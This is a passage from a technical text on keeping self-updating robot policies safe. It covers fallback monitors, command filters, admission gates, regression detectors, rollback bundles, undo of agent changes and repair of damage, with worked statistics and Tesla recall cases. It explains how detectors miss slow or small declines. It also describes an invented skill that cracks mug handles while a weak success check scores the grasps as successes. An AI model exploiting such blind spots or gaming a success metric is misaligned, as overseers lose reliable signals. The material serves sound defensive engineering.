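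Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, put this arrangement around a policy that keeps learning in service. Their monitor reduces the robot's state to a single number:

V = sᵀPs

Here s lists the robot's deviations from its target state, and the matrix P sets how much each one counts. The robot is within its safety envelope while V is at most 1. When V reaches a chosen threshold below 1, the safe controller takes over for a fixed number of control steps, then returns control to the learner. Both controllers run all the time, so the safe one always has a command ready. Its commands also replace the learner's unsafe ones in the training data, so the policy can learn from the takeover. Cao and colleagues tested the design on a simulated balancing task and a real four-legged robot. *Real-DRL* (2025) describes a similar design that also ran on a real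 four-legged robot.

The fallback needs protection from the software it backs up. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety functions on the same chip but in separate virtual machines, so that a late output from the network or an attack on it would not disable the monitor. They tried this on a physical pendulum and a small rover. A monitor that cautiously assumes a small region of attraction interrupts the learned controller more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reduces these interruptions for path-following robots by computing the region during operation and choosing among several safe controllers. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

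All these systems balance, walk or drive, and engineers can describe such motion with fairly simple equations. It is harder to specify what a safe controller should do with a wet, half-gripped mug, because stopping suddenly may spill hot coffee on someone.

The success rate can stay level after a bad update if the fallback takes over and completes attempts that would otherwise have failed. The team should therefore also count takeovers per hundred attempts and treat a rise as a warning.

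### A safety filter that stopped the robot

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin and colleagues tested a safety layer that filtered individual commands instead of switching controllers. It checked each command to a simulated robot against a speed cap, the edges of the workspace, a keep-out zone and a supposed force limit that actually measured speed. They sent the robot bursts of deliberately unsafe commands in 50 episodes of each of six tasks. The filter removed 98.2% to 100% of violations on the five single-arm tasks, but only 34.9% on the two-arm task, because it tracked only one arm.

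The filter achieved this by stopping the robot. The keep-out zone reached 5 centimetres either side of the centre of the workspace, and the software widened it by another 8 centimetres, so it covered space the arm had to cross. Whenever the arm was inside the zone, the filter replaced the whole command with zeros, which happened on 75% to 100% of steps, depending on the task.

No task succeeded with the filter on. This is weaker evidence of the problem than it sounds, because without the filter five of the tasks also never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded in only one of 50 episodes. The share of discarded commands is better evidence.

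An earlier version of the test had a different fault. The filter never received the arm's position and treated it as zero, which is inside the keep-out zone, so it blocked every command. Qin and colleagues noticed neither fault at first because they recorded violations and blocked commands but not completed tasks. They suggest checking that a filter lets through a recording of a successful job, and that the position it uses matches the one the robot reports. Reports on a safety layer should also give task success with the layer on and off.

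### Testing a detector with damaged versions

Qin and colleagues also damaged some versions on purpose to measure how well a gate and a detector handle bad updates. In the simulated task, from the robosuite collection, two arms had to bring a peg and a plate together and insert the peg. They ran 13 rounds of training with each of four random seeds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 they added random noise to the new version's weights, which gave twelve damaged versions. They compared versions by reward, which gives credit for partial progress, because complete insertions were too rare to reveal a decline.

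In the runs with a gate, the candidate and the incumbent each ran for 30 fresh episodes, and the candidate went into service only if its average reward was no more than 10% below the incumbent's. The gate stopped all twelve damaged versions. This result was nearly certain because Qin and colleagues chose a noise level that would put the damage well beyond the gate's limit. The measured losses ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%.

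The gate's effect on undamaged candidates is more informative. It refused 22.5% of them on average: none on two seeds, 40% on a third and 50% on a fourth. Ordinary training can also make a policy worse, and nobody established which of these candidates were good, so 22.5% isn't a false-alarm rate.

In other runs, every candidate went straight into service, and a detector restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The detector caught nine of the twelve damaged versions and was never triggered by an undamaged one. All three misses were on the same seed, where reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, too little to trigger the detector. With neither a gate nor a detector, damaged versions reduced reward by an average of 14.5%, and training usually made up the loss within about one more round.

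To find out how much damage the detector needs to see, Qin and colleagues took the final version from each seed and added noise at several levels. They tested three copies per seed at each level, with 30 episodes for each copy:

| Noise, relative to the spread of the weights | Average fall in reward, lowest to highest seed | Copies that set off the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.3% to −0.5% | 0 of 12 |
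| 0.05 | −7.7% to 0.9% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.1 | −3.0% to 4.2% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.15 | 1.7% to 7.1% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% to 12.7% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.35 | 10.9% to 21.7% | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.7% to 27.5% | 11 of 12 |

A negative fall is a gain. The twelve damaged versions in the main experiment had noise of 0.5, the easiest level to detect. Setting the trigger at 15% means accepting smaller losses. At that noise level, two of the four seeds had falls so close to the trigger that whether a particular fall set it off was a matter of chance.

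A slow decline could also escape this detector, because its reference moves with recent rewards. If reward fell by 7% every round, the median of the previous three rounds would be the reward from two rounds earlier, so the detector would always measure a fall of 1 − 0.93² = 13.5%. After ten rounds the robot would have lost about half its reward without setting off the detector. As with an admission gate, adding a comparison with a fixed older version would catch this decline.

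Qin and colleagues recommend putting a gate before the detector, since the detector can react only after a bad version is in service. Their figures come from one simulated task and one kind of damage, random noise, which weakens a policy overall. A real update may instead ruin one skill and leave the average almost unchanged.

### How long a small fall stays hidden

Suppose an update lowers the arm's success rate from 80% to 70%. In 30 episodes, the expected number of successes falls only from 24 to 21. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the team can raise an alarm only at 19 successes or fewer, and the updated policy would trigger it only 27% of the time. The updated policy would also have a 16% chance of scoring 24 or more, which is at least the number expected before the update.

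The number of episodes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the fall is approximately

n = [(1.645 √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 √(0.7 × 0.3))/0.1]² ≈ 109

The factor 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% in one direction, 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80%, and 0.1 is the size of the fall. The formula gives about 110 episodes, assuming the old rate is known to be exactly 80%. If the team has to measure the old rate again, it needs about 230 episodes with each version. If one arm in ten runs the new version while the others keep working with the old one, about 125 episodes with the new version are enough.

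At 20 mugs a day, that arm would take about six days to provide enough episodes. Releasing the update to all ten arms would cut this to less than a day, but the arms would drop roughly a dozen extra mugs before detection either way. The canary saves mugs while the team responds, because one arm drops two extra mugs a day and ten arms drop 20. It also leaves nine arms on the old version for comparison. If success falls on all ten arms, the update is probably not to blame.

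These numbers apply only if the team checks the results once. A team that checks every day needs a test designed for repeated checks, and usually more episodes. Rare harm can take much longer to notice. If grasp-14 broke a mug in one of every 200 episodes on average, a canary of 125 episodes would have a 53% chance of seeing no breakage. Near misses, peak forces and fallback takeovers happen more often than breakages, so they can give an earlier warning.

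### From the live version to the cause

Suppose arm 3's success rate has clearly fallen since the arm received grasp-14. Qin and colleagues point out that knowing which version was live when behaviour changed doesn't prove that the version caused the change. The gripper pads may have worn, the camera may have moved, or the kitchen may have bought heavier mugs.

The quickest check is to run grasp-13 again, alternating with grasp-14 on the same arm and the same day. If both now succeed 70% of the time, the cause is probably outside the update and restoring grasp-13 won't help.

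If grasp-13 does better, the team still has to find out why grasp-14 does worse. A single-component swap changes one part and leaves everything else as it was. In an invented example, the arm also received a new camera calibration that week, and the team runs 200 trials of each combination. Grasp-14 succeeds 79% of the time with the old calibration and 61% with the new one, while grasp-13 succeeds 78% and 77% of the time. Neither change does harm alone, but grasp-14 relies on the old calibration, so undoing either change would fix the problem. A team that tested only the most recent change would blame whichever one came second.

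Qin and colleagues used a swap to explain a failure in their peg task. Four modules took turns controlling the robot on a fixed schedule, and the robot often inserted the peg but lost it before the episode ended. The team suspected the timed handovers, so they kept the same modules but changed the rule so that whichever module was in control when the peg went in stayed in control. Under the fixed schedule, the robot still held the peg at the end of 4 of the 58 episodes in which it had inserted it. Under the new rule, it did so in 32 of 56, and results improved on all four seeds. This is much stronger evidence that the handovers caused the failure than the logs that had suggested the idea, although four seeds are few and the starting positions differed between the two sets of runs.

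Replay takes less work because the robot doesn't have to move. An engineer feeds the recorded images and sensor readings from a failed grasp to both versions and looks for the first step at which their commands differ. If grasp-14 closes the gripper 0.2 seconds earlier, the engineer can test that difference next. Like shadow running, replay can only suggest a cause, so the engineer still needs physical trials to confirm that closing early makes the robot drop mugs.

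### Searching sixteen updates

Sometimes a team notices a fault only after many updates. Suppose version 0 worked, version 16 doesn't, and one update separates each version from the next. Testing the versions in order could take 15 tests, but a binary search needs only four. The team tests version 8 first. If it has the fault, the harmful update is among the first eight; otherwise, it is among the last eight. Each further test halves the number of possible updates, from eight to four, then two, then one.

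The method assumes that one update introduced the fault and that every later version has it. If update 5 caused the fault, update 9 happened to hide it and update 12 brought it back, version 8 would test as bad, and the search would find update 5 but miss update 12's effect. Each old version must also still run with the components it was built for, and the hardware must not change much during the search. Even under these conditions, the search only finds the update at which the fault first appeared. As with the camera calibration, that update may be harmless without an earlier one.

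Because trials are noisy, the search can end at the wrong update. If each comparison has a 5% chance of being wrong, all four are right with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, so the search fails almost one time in five. The 110-episode test would do worse, because it misses a real drop 20% of the time. If the first update caused the harm, all four versions tested would be bad, and the test would detect all four with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%.

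The whole search stays below a 5% error rate if each of its four comparisons has an error rate of about 1.25%, both for calling a good version bad and for calling a bad one good. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 70% one this reliably takes about 370 episodes per version, or 1,480 for the search. If the fault had cut success to 50%, 46 episodes per version would be enough, or 184 in total. Before starting the search, the team should therefore look for conditions that make the fault more obvious, such as using wet mugs if those are what the arm mostly drops.

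A simulator can run these episodes quickly if it reproduces the fault, which the team should check first by simulating versions 0 and 16. If the simulated results don't differ, the search has to use the real arm.

### From a bad update to the data behind it

When the harmful update is a retrained policy, the fault may come from a few of its training episodes. The lineage graph lists the 420 episodes behind grasp-14 but can't show which ones mattered. Data attribution is an attempt to estimate how much each episode contributed.

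The most direct method is to leave some episodes out and train again. If the team suspects the 22 new attempts in which a person took over, it can train a version without them and compare it on the arm with the version trained on all the episodes. As when comparing training procedures, the team should repeat each training run. Testing every episode separately would take 420 more training runs, plus physical trials for each, so a team can test only groups of episodes.

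Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. For a policy trained on n episodes, the estimated change in success from removing episode i is

change in success ≈ (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

The term ∇ℓᵢ is the direction of weight change that increases episode i's training error fastest. H describes how sharply the total training error curves, which is needed to estimate how far the weights would move without the episode. The vector g is the direction of weight change that raises the success rate fastest. If the result is positive, the policy should improve without the episode.

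For an image classifier, software can calculate g directly from the test examples. A robot's success also depends on how the mug slides and tips, which nobody can differentiate, but the team can estimate g from trials. For each attempt, the software works out which change in the weights would have made the robot's actions more likely. It then averages these changes, counting successful attempts positively and failed ones negatively. An episode looks harmful if it taught the policy to act as the robot did in the failed attempts.

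The estimate is rough because forty trials give a noisy g, H is too large to calculate exactly for a big network, and the formula describes small changes, while removing a whole group of episodes may change the policy a lot. A sensible use is to pick out perhaps 20 suspicious episodes, have a person watch them, and retrain without the ones that look wrong. If the new version doesn't beat grasp-14 in held-out trials, the team hasn't found the cause.

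### A faulty update to 11,728 cars

Tesla's records document one harmful update almost hour by hour. Tesla's engineers wrote the update, so this was not self-modification, but noticing and tracing it took similar work. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, the company released firmware 2021.36.5.2 late on Saturday 23 October 2021 to cars in a limited early-access programme for its driver-assistance software. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* identifies the release as FSD Beta 10.3, a name that the recall report doesn't use.

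By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both.

That evening Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault and traced it to a lost connection between two chips. The connection could fail when a car woke from a mode in which one of the chips sleeps. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could produce wrong speeds for nearby vehicles, which led to the false warnings and braking. After a night of tests, Tesla began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning. In its first filing, on 29 October, Tesla reported that all but 17 of the cars had installed that version or a later one.

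The company knew of no crashes or injuries. It received 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault, about one for every 300 cars. The small release limited the number of people at risk but was large enough for a fault that affected only some drives to show up overnight. The stopgap created another risk, because a car with automatic braking switched off also won't brake for a real obstacle.

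The cause was easy to find because the trouble began within a day of a single release and the engineers could trigger the fault whenever they wanted. But when a policy drops 30% of mugs instead of 20%, one attempt can't show whether a given version has the fault, so a search through its versions can take hundreds of episodes.

Another Tesla update, a "rolling stop" function that let cars pass stop signs without fully stopping, stayed in service for 15 months. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) gives its release date as 20 October 2020. On 20 January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, the company decided to recall it. A malfunction detector would have found nothing wrong, because the cars were doing what Tesla had designed them to do. Similarly, a robot arm that learned to swing full mugs quickly past people's faces could score well on every grasp, so someone also has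 to watch how the robot does its work.

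## Restoring an earlier version

If grasp-13 does better than grasp-14 when the team alternates them on arm 3, the team will want to restore grasp-13. Loading its weights takes seconds, but the arm may be holding a mug at that moment, and the settings, notes and hardware around the policy may have changed since grasp-13 last ran. Lonkar therefore advises teams to prepare rollback as a recovery procedure and test it in advance.

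### The procedure

Either a detector or a person may start a rollback. For arm 3, the steps might be:

1. Bring the arm to a safe state. It puts down whatever it is holding, backs away from people and objects, and stops.
2. Stop learning. Pause training runs, note-taking and edits to the skill library, and block new adoptions. Then save a copy of everything as it stands.
3. Choose the target version, usually the most recent one with good test results on this arm.
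4. Restore the whole bundle that belongs to that version, and switch to it in a single step so that a crash can't leave the arm with a mixture.
5. Check that the restored version suits the present hardware, site and safety rules.
6. Run a short test, first on recorded data and then on the arm.
7. Resume work under tighter limits, such as a lower speed and a person watching. Keep learning off until the arm has worked normally for a set period.

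Learning has to stop early because a training run that began from grasp-14 might otherwise finish overnight and replace grasp-13. The copy saved in step 2 preserves the evidence for a diagnosis and lets the team reverse the rollback if grasp-13 turns out to be worse.

Choosing which version to restore can be difficult when the fault is old. If a search through 16 updates traces the fault to update 12, the team would normally restore version 11, but this also removes updates 13 to 16. It can put back any of these that don't depend on update 12, one at a time, through the admission gate. Retrained policies usually do depend on it, because each training run starts from the previous weights.

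### Switching in the middle of a grasp

Many recent policies output a short sequence of movements at once, which Luo and colleagues call an action chunk. If the software swaps policies while arm 3 is lifting a mug, the arm may finish a chunk from grasp-14 and then receive one from grasp-13 that doesn't continue the same motion. Grasp-13's training data may also not include this situation. If every attempt in that data began with an empty gripper, grasp-13's first command may be to open the fingers.

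Unlike a fallback controller, grasp-13 has no known set of states it can recover from, so the arm should finish or abandon the grasp under the controller that began it. If that controller is dangerous, the fallback takes over, and the version changes only after the arm has stopped.

Some simulated results seem to suggest the opposite. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) tested what happens when a robot's camera view changes partway through a task. Every policy succeeded more often, by 3.0 to 20.4 percentage points, when it continued from where the robot was than when the experimenters first moved the robot back. This is probably because a robot partway through a motion has less left to do with the changed view. But the policy itself stayed the same in these tests. The comparison also left out cases in which the robot was touching an object when the view changed, so it gives no evidence about a robot with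 a mug in its gripper.

*Rewind-IL* (2026) describes one way to reach a safe state. First, a vision-language model picks out states in the training episodes from which the robot could sensibly restart. While the robot runs, the software compares successive action chunks and raises an alarm if their disagreement exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. The robot then physically returns to one of the chosen states, and the software clears any stored actions before restarting the policy. Rewind-IL restarts the same policy, but changing to another version needs the same precautions.

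### What the bundle contains

The components that a team saves and restores together as a versioned bundle depend on what the robot can change.

| Component | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights or adapter | The weights file; for an adapter, also its exact base model | The adapter corrects a model it never learned with |
| Skill library | Every skill, with its version and its status in the planner | The planner calls a skill that has changed or gone |
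| Memory | The notes and the format that stores them | Advice about the abandoned policy steers the old one |
| Action-normalisation statistics | The numbers that convert the network's output into movements | The arm moves too far or not far enough |
| Calibration | The values, their date and the measuring routine | The arm reaches for the wrong place |
| Optimiser state | The running averages and step sizes that training uses | Later training starts in an unsuitable direction |
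| Evaluator | The detector, its thresholds and any written criteria | New scores can't be compared with old ones |
| Training code | The code, its settings and the dataset lock | The next update repeats the fault |

Wang and Qi's platform for software agents undoes a change to the weights by switching back to the previous adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. This works only if the platform has kept that adapter. A robot that overwrites its only copy of the weights during training has nothing to switch back to, so it should save a copy before each training run.

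Optimiser state matters only if the robot will keep learning. In many training programs, this state includes a running average of recent weight changes, which the program uses to choose the next step. If that average comes from grasp-14, the first steps after the rollback will push grasp-13's weights in directions that suited grasp-14. The team can restore the state saved with grasp-13, or clear the grasp-14 state and begin with small steps.

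Lonkar's list of what a recovery package may need also covers the software surrounding these components, including the versions of tools and interfaces, switches that turn features on or off, and the rules that route tasks. If an update changed the memory's format, the package also needs a program to convert it back.

A rollback can easily miss something that needs restoring. When Qin and colleagues rolled back their deliberately damaged policies, the software restored the saved version but did not rebuild each module's own record of the best version so far. A module could therefore compare new candidates with the reward of a version no longer in use. Qin and colleagues noted the problem and accepted it. In a working robot, an unusually high old reward could block good updates.

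### Old weights with new settings

Suppose the team decides on 20 October to return arm 3 to grasp-13, and restores only the weights. This example is invented, but each mistake in it is easy to make.

The policy network doesn't output millimetres. It outputs a number that other software converts, using the average and spread of the movements in the training data:

movement = average + spread × output

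For grasp-13, the forward movements in each control step had an average of zero and a spread of 10 millimetres. The attempts added for grasp-14 included larger movements by people, which raised the spread to 15 millimetres. If grasp-13's weights run with grasp-14's statistics, the hash of the weights file is still correct, but an output of 0.8 moves the gripper 12 millimetres instead of 8, and a finger may knock the mug over.

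Restoring an earlier policy can also make notes in the robot's memory misleading. While grasp-14 was in service, the language model wrote the note "aim at the rim; the policy corrects sideways". This was good advice for grasp-14, but grasp-13 never learned to make that correction, so following the note would lead it to try the grasps that it misses. Returning all the notes to their state on 5 October would remove this one, but also a useful note that someone has moved the mugs to another shelf. It's safer to restore the old notes and then add back later ones that don't depend on the policy.

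A rollback should restore the software's settings but keep current measurements of the robot's body, such as the camera calibration. The provenance record lists the 5 October calibration as part of the version to restore, which was sensible when the engineer wrote it. But if someone knocked the camera on 12 October and the team recalibrated it, the old calibration is now wrong. Even with the correct calibration, the team may have to move the camera back if grasp-13 learned directly from camera images, because the mug now appears in a different part of the picture.

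Safety limits shouldn't go back to their old values automatically either. If the team has lowered the force limit from 15 to 12 newtons since 5 October, the restored version has to work within 12 newtons.

### Checking the old version against the present robot

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes four compatibility checks for a new version of a robot skill. The system keeps earlier versions in a registry, separately from active versions and candidates, and a rollback controller can restore one. The same checks are useful for an old version, because the rest of the robot may have changed since that version was last used.

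The interface check tests whether the planner can still call the skill with the same inputs, outputs and dependencies. The permissions check compares what the skill may do with the current safety rules. The behaviour check compares success, timing, retries, rule violations and other signs of trouble in recorded runs. The recovery check tests whether, if the version fails, the robot can stop safely, a fallback is available, and the monitor would detect the failure.

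A new version can do its job well and still break the rollback procedure. In an example from Qin and colleagues, an upgraded grasping skill succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check before each grasp. The force stays under the hard limit and the check was optional, so the rules allow every individual action. But the rollback procedure relied on that check. It is best to discover this before adoption, when the team can still reject the new version or write another rollback procedure.

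Qin and colleagues tested rollback on a simulated arm by adding sensor noise, delays and unfamiliar object positions after an upgrade. Of 240 rollbacks, 79.6% returned the robot to a safe, working state. Leaving out the recovery check before adoption lowered the figure to 58.3%, although they calculated this from earlier runs rather than repeating the whole experiment. The disturbances came from outside the upgrade, which may help explain why task success recovered only partly after a rollback.

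One failure in five is a high rate for a last safeguard, and a real arm could fail more often. Qin and colleagues point out that their simulator can restore the robot's state instantly, whereas a physical arm has to move to a safe pose while it may be touching something. A rollback plan therefore needs to cover what happens if the rollback itself fails. Arm 3, for example, could stay stopped and call a person.

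The easiest way to test a restored system is to replay recorded camera images through it, which takes no robot time. When the team saves a bundle, they can include a few hundred images and the movements, in millimetres, that the policy produced from them. The restored system should reproduce those movements to within rounding error if the software uses the same random numbers. This test would catch the wrong normalisation statistics, but only if it compares the final movements, not the network's raw output.

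A short physical test can then show whether the arm still works at all. Grasp-13 held the mug in 60% of its held-out trials. Suppose a faulty restore would cut this to 20%. If the team runs 20 grasps and requires at least 8 successes, a correct restore passes 98% of the time and a faulty one passes 3% of the time. A version with a 50% success rate would still pass 87% of the time, so this test can't confirm that the old performance has fully returned.

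### Measuring how much of the old behaviour came back

Wang and Qi define two measures using a fixed set of test tasks. Restoration fidelity is the share of tasks whose outcome after the undo matches the outcome before the update. Blast radius is the share of tasks whose outcome changed while the update was live.

Both measures need a baseline, because even an agent that hasn't been updated may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Wang and Qi ran their unchanged airline booking agent twice. On 20 tasks, 95% of outcomes matched, so even a perfect undo should score about 95%. On a set of 50 tasks, 8% of outcomes changed by chance.

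They then changed the agent's prompt and restored the saved original. Fidelity was 95%, the same as the baseline, with an uncertainty of about 4 points either way. This was expected, since the restored prompt was identical to the old one, but it gives a standard for judging other kinds of undo.

Wang and Qi imitated a team that has kept no copy by hiding the original prompt and asking the software to write a change that would undo the update. On 30 tasks with a baseline of 98%, the three changes it wrote had fidelity of 75%, 83% and 90%, an average of 16 points below the baseline (95% interval 7 to 27). The agent's admission gate rejected all three, so none would have gone into service. The three were close rewrites of one another, so they effectively test only one kind of undo.

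There is still a strong case for keeping copies, because a regenerated undo has to pass the same evaluator that approved the mistake, while restoring a saved copy requires no new judgment about how to write the undo. For a robot, the equivalent of a regenerated undo would be training a policy to "unlearn" grasp-14. Wang and Qi tested only prompts, so their 16-point figure can't be used to estimate the effect for weights.

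Wang and Qi's blast radius results measure the effects of a change before anyone undoes it. Three updates that passed the gate changed the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of the 50 tasks. The average was 17% (interval 8 to 27) after subtracting the 8% due to chance. Across the three updates, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average success rate barely moved, and a monitor that tracked only this rate would have missed nearly all of the change. Wang and Qi call the measure a lower bound because it covers only the test tasks and leaves out side effects such as a refund the agent has already issued.

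Robots have a much noisier baseline. If arm 3 had a 60% chance of holding the mug on every trial, the outcomes of two sets of trials with the same policy would match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Wang and Qi's agent matched far more often because it tended to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. Yu ran a simulated robot policy twice, and the outcomes matched 78% of the time. A robotics team therefore has to measure its own baseline, and will usually learn more from comparing recorded movements than from matching single outcomes.

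### Removing one change and keeping the rest

A prompt is easy to restore because it is a single piece of text. Other updates to a harness change several settings, files and lists, and the team may want to undo one update while keeping everything added since. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in the harnesses of software agents.

The correct way to undo an update depends on the robot's state before the update. Suppose an update sets the number of grasp retries to 4 across the fleet. Arm 3 previously allowed 2 retries, arm 7 allowed 3, and arm 9 had no such setting and used a default. Writing "2" everywhere would be right only for arm 3. The correct undo sets arm 7 back to 3 and deletes the setting on arm 9. After the update, all three arms have the same value, so nobody can work out the old values from the new state.

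EvoUndo therefore captures the prior state before the update runs. In slightly simplified notation:

restored state = u(m(s), w(s), r)

The state before the update is s, and the state after it is m(s). The record w(s) holds the old values and whether each one existed. The receipt r lists anything the update created that no one could have recorded in advance, such as a network connection. The undo program u takes m(s), w(s) and r, and its result must match s. A separate check compares the states before and after the update to find effects that the update's author failed to declare. In a test with 300 incomplete declarations, this check caught every one.

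Sah and colleagues had a language model write one modification for each of 600 tasks. The modification improved the agent's capability in 478 cases. The undo supplied with it worked across a range of starting states in 281 of these cases and failed in the other 197. All 478 modifications would have passed an ordinary performance test.

They then asked how many of the 197 failures were recoverable in principle. A program with full access to the earlier state built undos directly, using one of two sets of commands. The basic set could restore settings, prompts, registered tools and task routing, which was enough for 48 of the failures. The richer set could also restore files, network connections, event listeners (code that runs when something happens) and the order of steps in a processing chain, and it could undo changes to several of these in reverse order. It was enough for 191. The other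 six exposed faults in the program that built the undos, so they may be recoverable too.

Most of the 48 involved registered tools, which the basic commands already covered, but the language model had trouble finding what to restore. With only a general description of the error, it repaired none of the 48 in four attempts each. When the feedback gave the exact location and the remaining difference, it repaired 38. The further 143 mostly involved ordered processing steps, files and connections, which the basic commands didn't cover. More detailed feedback didn't help with these, but with the richer commands the model repaired 142.

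The order of steps in a robot's harness also matters. Suppose arm 3 checks for a nearby person, then checks the force, then retries the grasp. If an update inserts a new check at the front and the undo puts the old steps back in the wrong order, the arm may retry the grasp before it checks for a person. Comparing the original and restored lists without regard to order would miss this error, because both contain the same steps.

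An undo also needs testing from several starting states. Sah and colleagues tested undos on 300 new tasks. When they checked each undo from only two starting states, 16.8% of the undos they accepted were false positives. They saw none when they used 20 starting states, but the stricter test also rejected some sound undos, and the share of tasks with an accepted repair fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

Saved copies of the affected parts did better than these generated programs wherever such copies were possible. Sah and colleagues applied an update, made a later, legitimate change, and then tried to undo only the update. Restoring a snapshot of the whole harness failed in all 300 cases because it erased the later change. Restoring only the parts that the update had changed worked in all 300 cases when the later change was elsewhere, compared with 243 for EvoUndo. When both changes affected the same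 part, such as the same list, restoring saved parts worked in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131.

For a robot, this means saving the old value of everything an update changes, even if the team also saves the complete bundle. The team can then easily remove a skill that nothing else uses. Removing grasp-14 from grasp-15 is much harder because grasp-15 was trained from grasp-14's weights, so the team has to go back to grasp-13. Sah and colleagues got all their results from software states held in memory and did not model outside systems.

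### How many versions to keep

How many earlier versions a team needs to keep depends mainly on how long a fault can stay hidden. With one arm, a team may need about six days to detect a ten-point fall in success. If the arm adopts an update every night, several newer versions will be built on the bad one by then, and a team that kept only the previous version would have no clean one to restore. Some faults last much longer. Tesla's rolling-stop function was in service for 15 months. If a robot had a similar problem for that long, a team that kept a year of versions would have none from before it began.

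Storage is rarely a reason to keep so few versions. A policy with 3 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes, so a year of nightly versions takes up about 2.2 terabytes. If each update is instead a 50-megabyte adapter on a frozen model, a year of adapters takes up about 18 gigabytes.

A reasonable plan for arm 3 would be to keep every version for three months and one version per week after that. A search could then narrow an older fault down to one week's updates. Some versions should stay regardless of age: the one the arm was delivered with, the admission gate's fixed reference versions, and the last version approved for each combination of gripper and camera still in use.

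A stored version is useful only if it still runs. A new operating system or camera driver can stop an old policy from loading, and nobody will notice until they need the policy. The team should restore an old bundle on one arm about once a month and record how long it takes.

### When the old version no longer fits

Even a perfect copy can fail on a body that has changed. To lift a mug of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

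F = mg/(2μ)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and μ measures the friction between pad and mug. A mug of 0.35 kilograms needs 5.7 newtons with new pads (μ = 0.3) and 8.6 newtons with worn ones (μ = 0.2). If grasp-13 learned to press with 8 newtons, it held this mug safely in September and will drop it now. Going back to grasp-12 won't help if that version learned on new pads too. Fitting new pads may be the better repair, and the team should try that before it concludes that the software is at fault.

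The site can change as well. Under the scheme in *Governed Capability Evolution*, the same version may be acceptable in simulation, need restrictions on a real robot, and need a person's approval where people share the workspace. If staff have started preparing food beside arm 3 since September, grasp-13's old approval no longer covers the kitchen, even though the policy hasn't changed.

If several of the conditions listed with grasp-13's test results have changed, grasp-14 at half speed may be safer than grasp-13 at full speed. A few paired trials on the current hardware can help the team decide. If no stored version passes, arm 3 should do only jobs its scripted motions can handle, or stay out of service, until the team has tested a new policy on the arm's current gripper.

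## Repairing what a restored version leaves behind

Restoring an old version changes what a robot does next but doesn't undo what the bad version has already done. In an invented case from the same fleet of ten arms, arm 6 has adopted eleven updates. Update 7 added a skill for mugs that slip, in which the arm grips the handle with 15 newtons, the most its limit allows. About one handle in ten cracks. The success detector checks only whether the mug leaves the table, so it scored these grasps as successes. After 20 days someone notices the cracks, and the team removes the skill.

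By then, updates 8 to 11 have retrained the policy on episodes in which the arm used the skill, and arms 2 and 9 have imported it.

| What remains | In this case | What the team can do | What may be out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged objects and worn parts | Cracked mugs, worn gripper pads | Inspect, repair, replace | Damage that nobody finds |
| Actions already taken | Cracked mugs served to people | Warn people, compensate them | An injury |
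| Experience from the bad version | 90 hard squeezes labelled as successes | Set aside or relabel | Forces that nobody recorded |
| Later updates | Updates 8 to 11 | Revert, retrain or unlearn | Proof that no trace is left |
| Copies on other robots | The skill on arms 2 and 9 | Recall | Copies missing from the records |

Luo and colleagues report that, for self-evolving language-model agents, the evidence is strongest for keeping bad updates out and containing them locally, and weakest for repairing what later versions inherit. They cite *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) that draws on 683 papers. The survey itself is slightly milder, calling the evidence for such repairs "sparse". This is partly because a repair has to hold everywhere the fault could reappear, whereas one successful attempt is enough to demonstrate an attack.

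### Damage that software can't undo

Because a rollback can't reverse actions outside the software, as Lonkar notes, Luo and colleagues want limits on a robot's trials, and a way to stop them, in place before anyone adopts an update. A short formula shows why:

expected damage = p × n × c

The expected cost of the damage is npc, where n is the number of times the skill is used, p is the chance that one use causes damage, and c is the average cost of that damage. A rollback only stops n from growing. Limits set beforehand can reduce all three: a lower force limit reduces p, a small release reduces n, and using plastic mugs during the trial period reduces c. Arm 6 used the skill 90 times and cracked about nine handles. At that rate, it would have cracked about two in the first 20 uses, and a person inspecting the mugs then would have had a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of finding at least one.

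Some learning methods have such limits built in. According to Luo and colleagues, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) let a robot explore only while it can return to a home state with a chosen probability. Recovery RL, a 2021 method tried in simulation and on a surgical robot, estimates the chance of violating a constraint and switches to a learned recovery policy when that chance crosses a threshold. Arm 6 could always return home and never exceeded its force limit, so neither method would have saved the mugs unless someone had listed cracks as a hazard.

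Once the damage has happened, the team should first warn the people who use the kitchen, even before it finishes its diagnosis, because a cracked handle may hold for weeks and then break when the mug is full of hot coffee. The team can then inspect the mugs for damage that nobody has seen. The provenance record gives the dates and the arms involved, which may narrow the search to 300 mugs. Checking them all at a minute each takes five hours. Checking a sample would take less time, but it would leave other cracked mugs in the cupboard.

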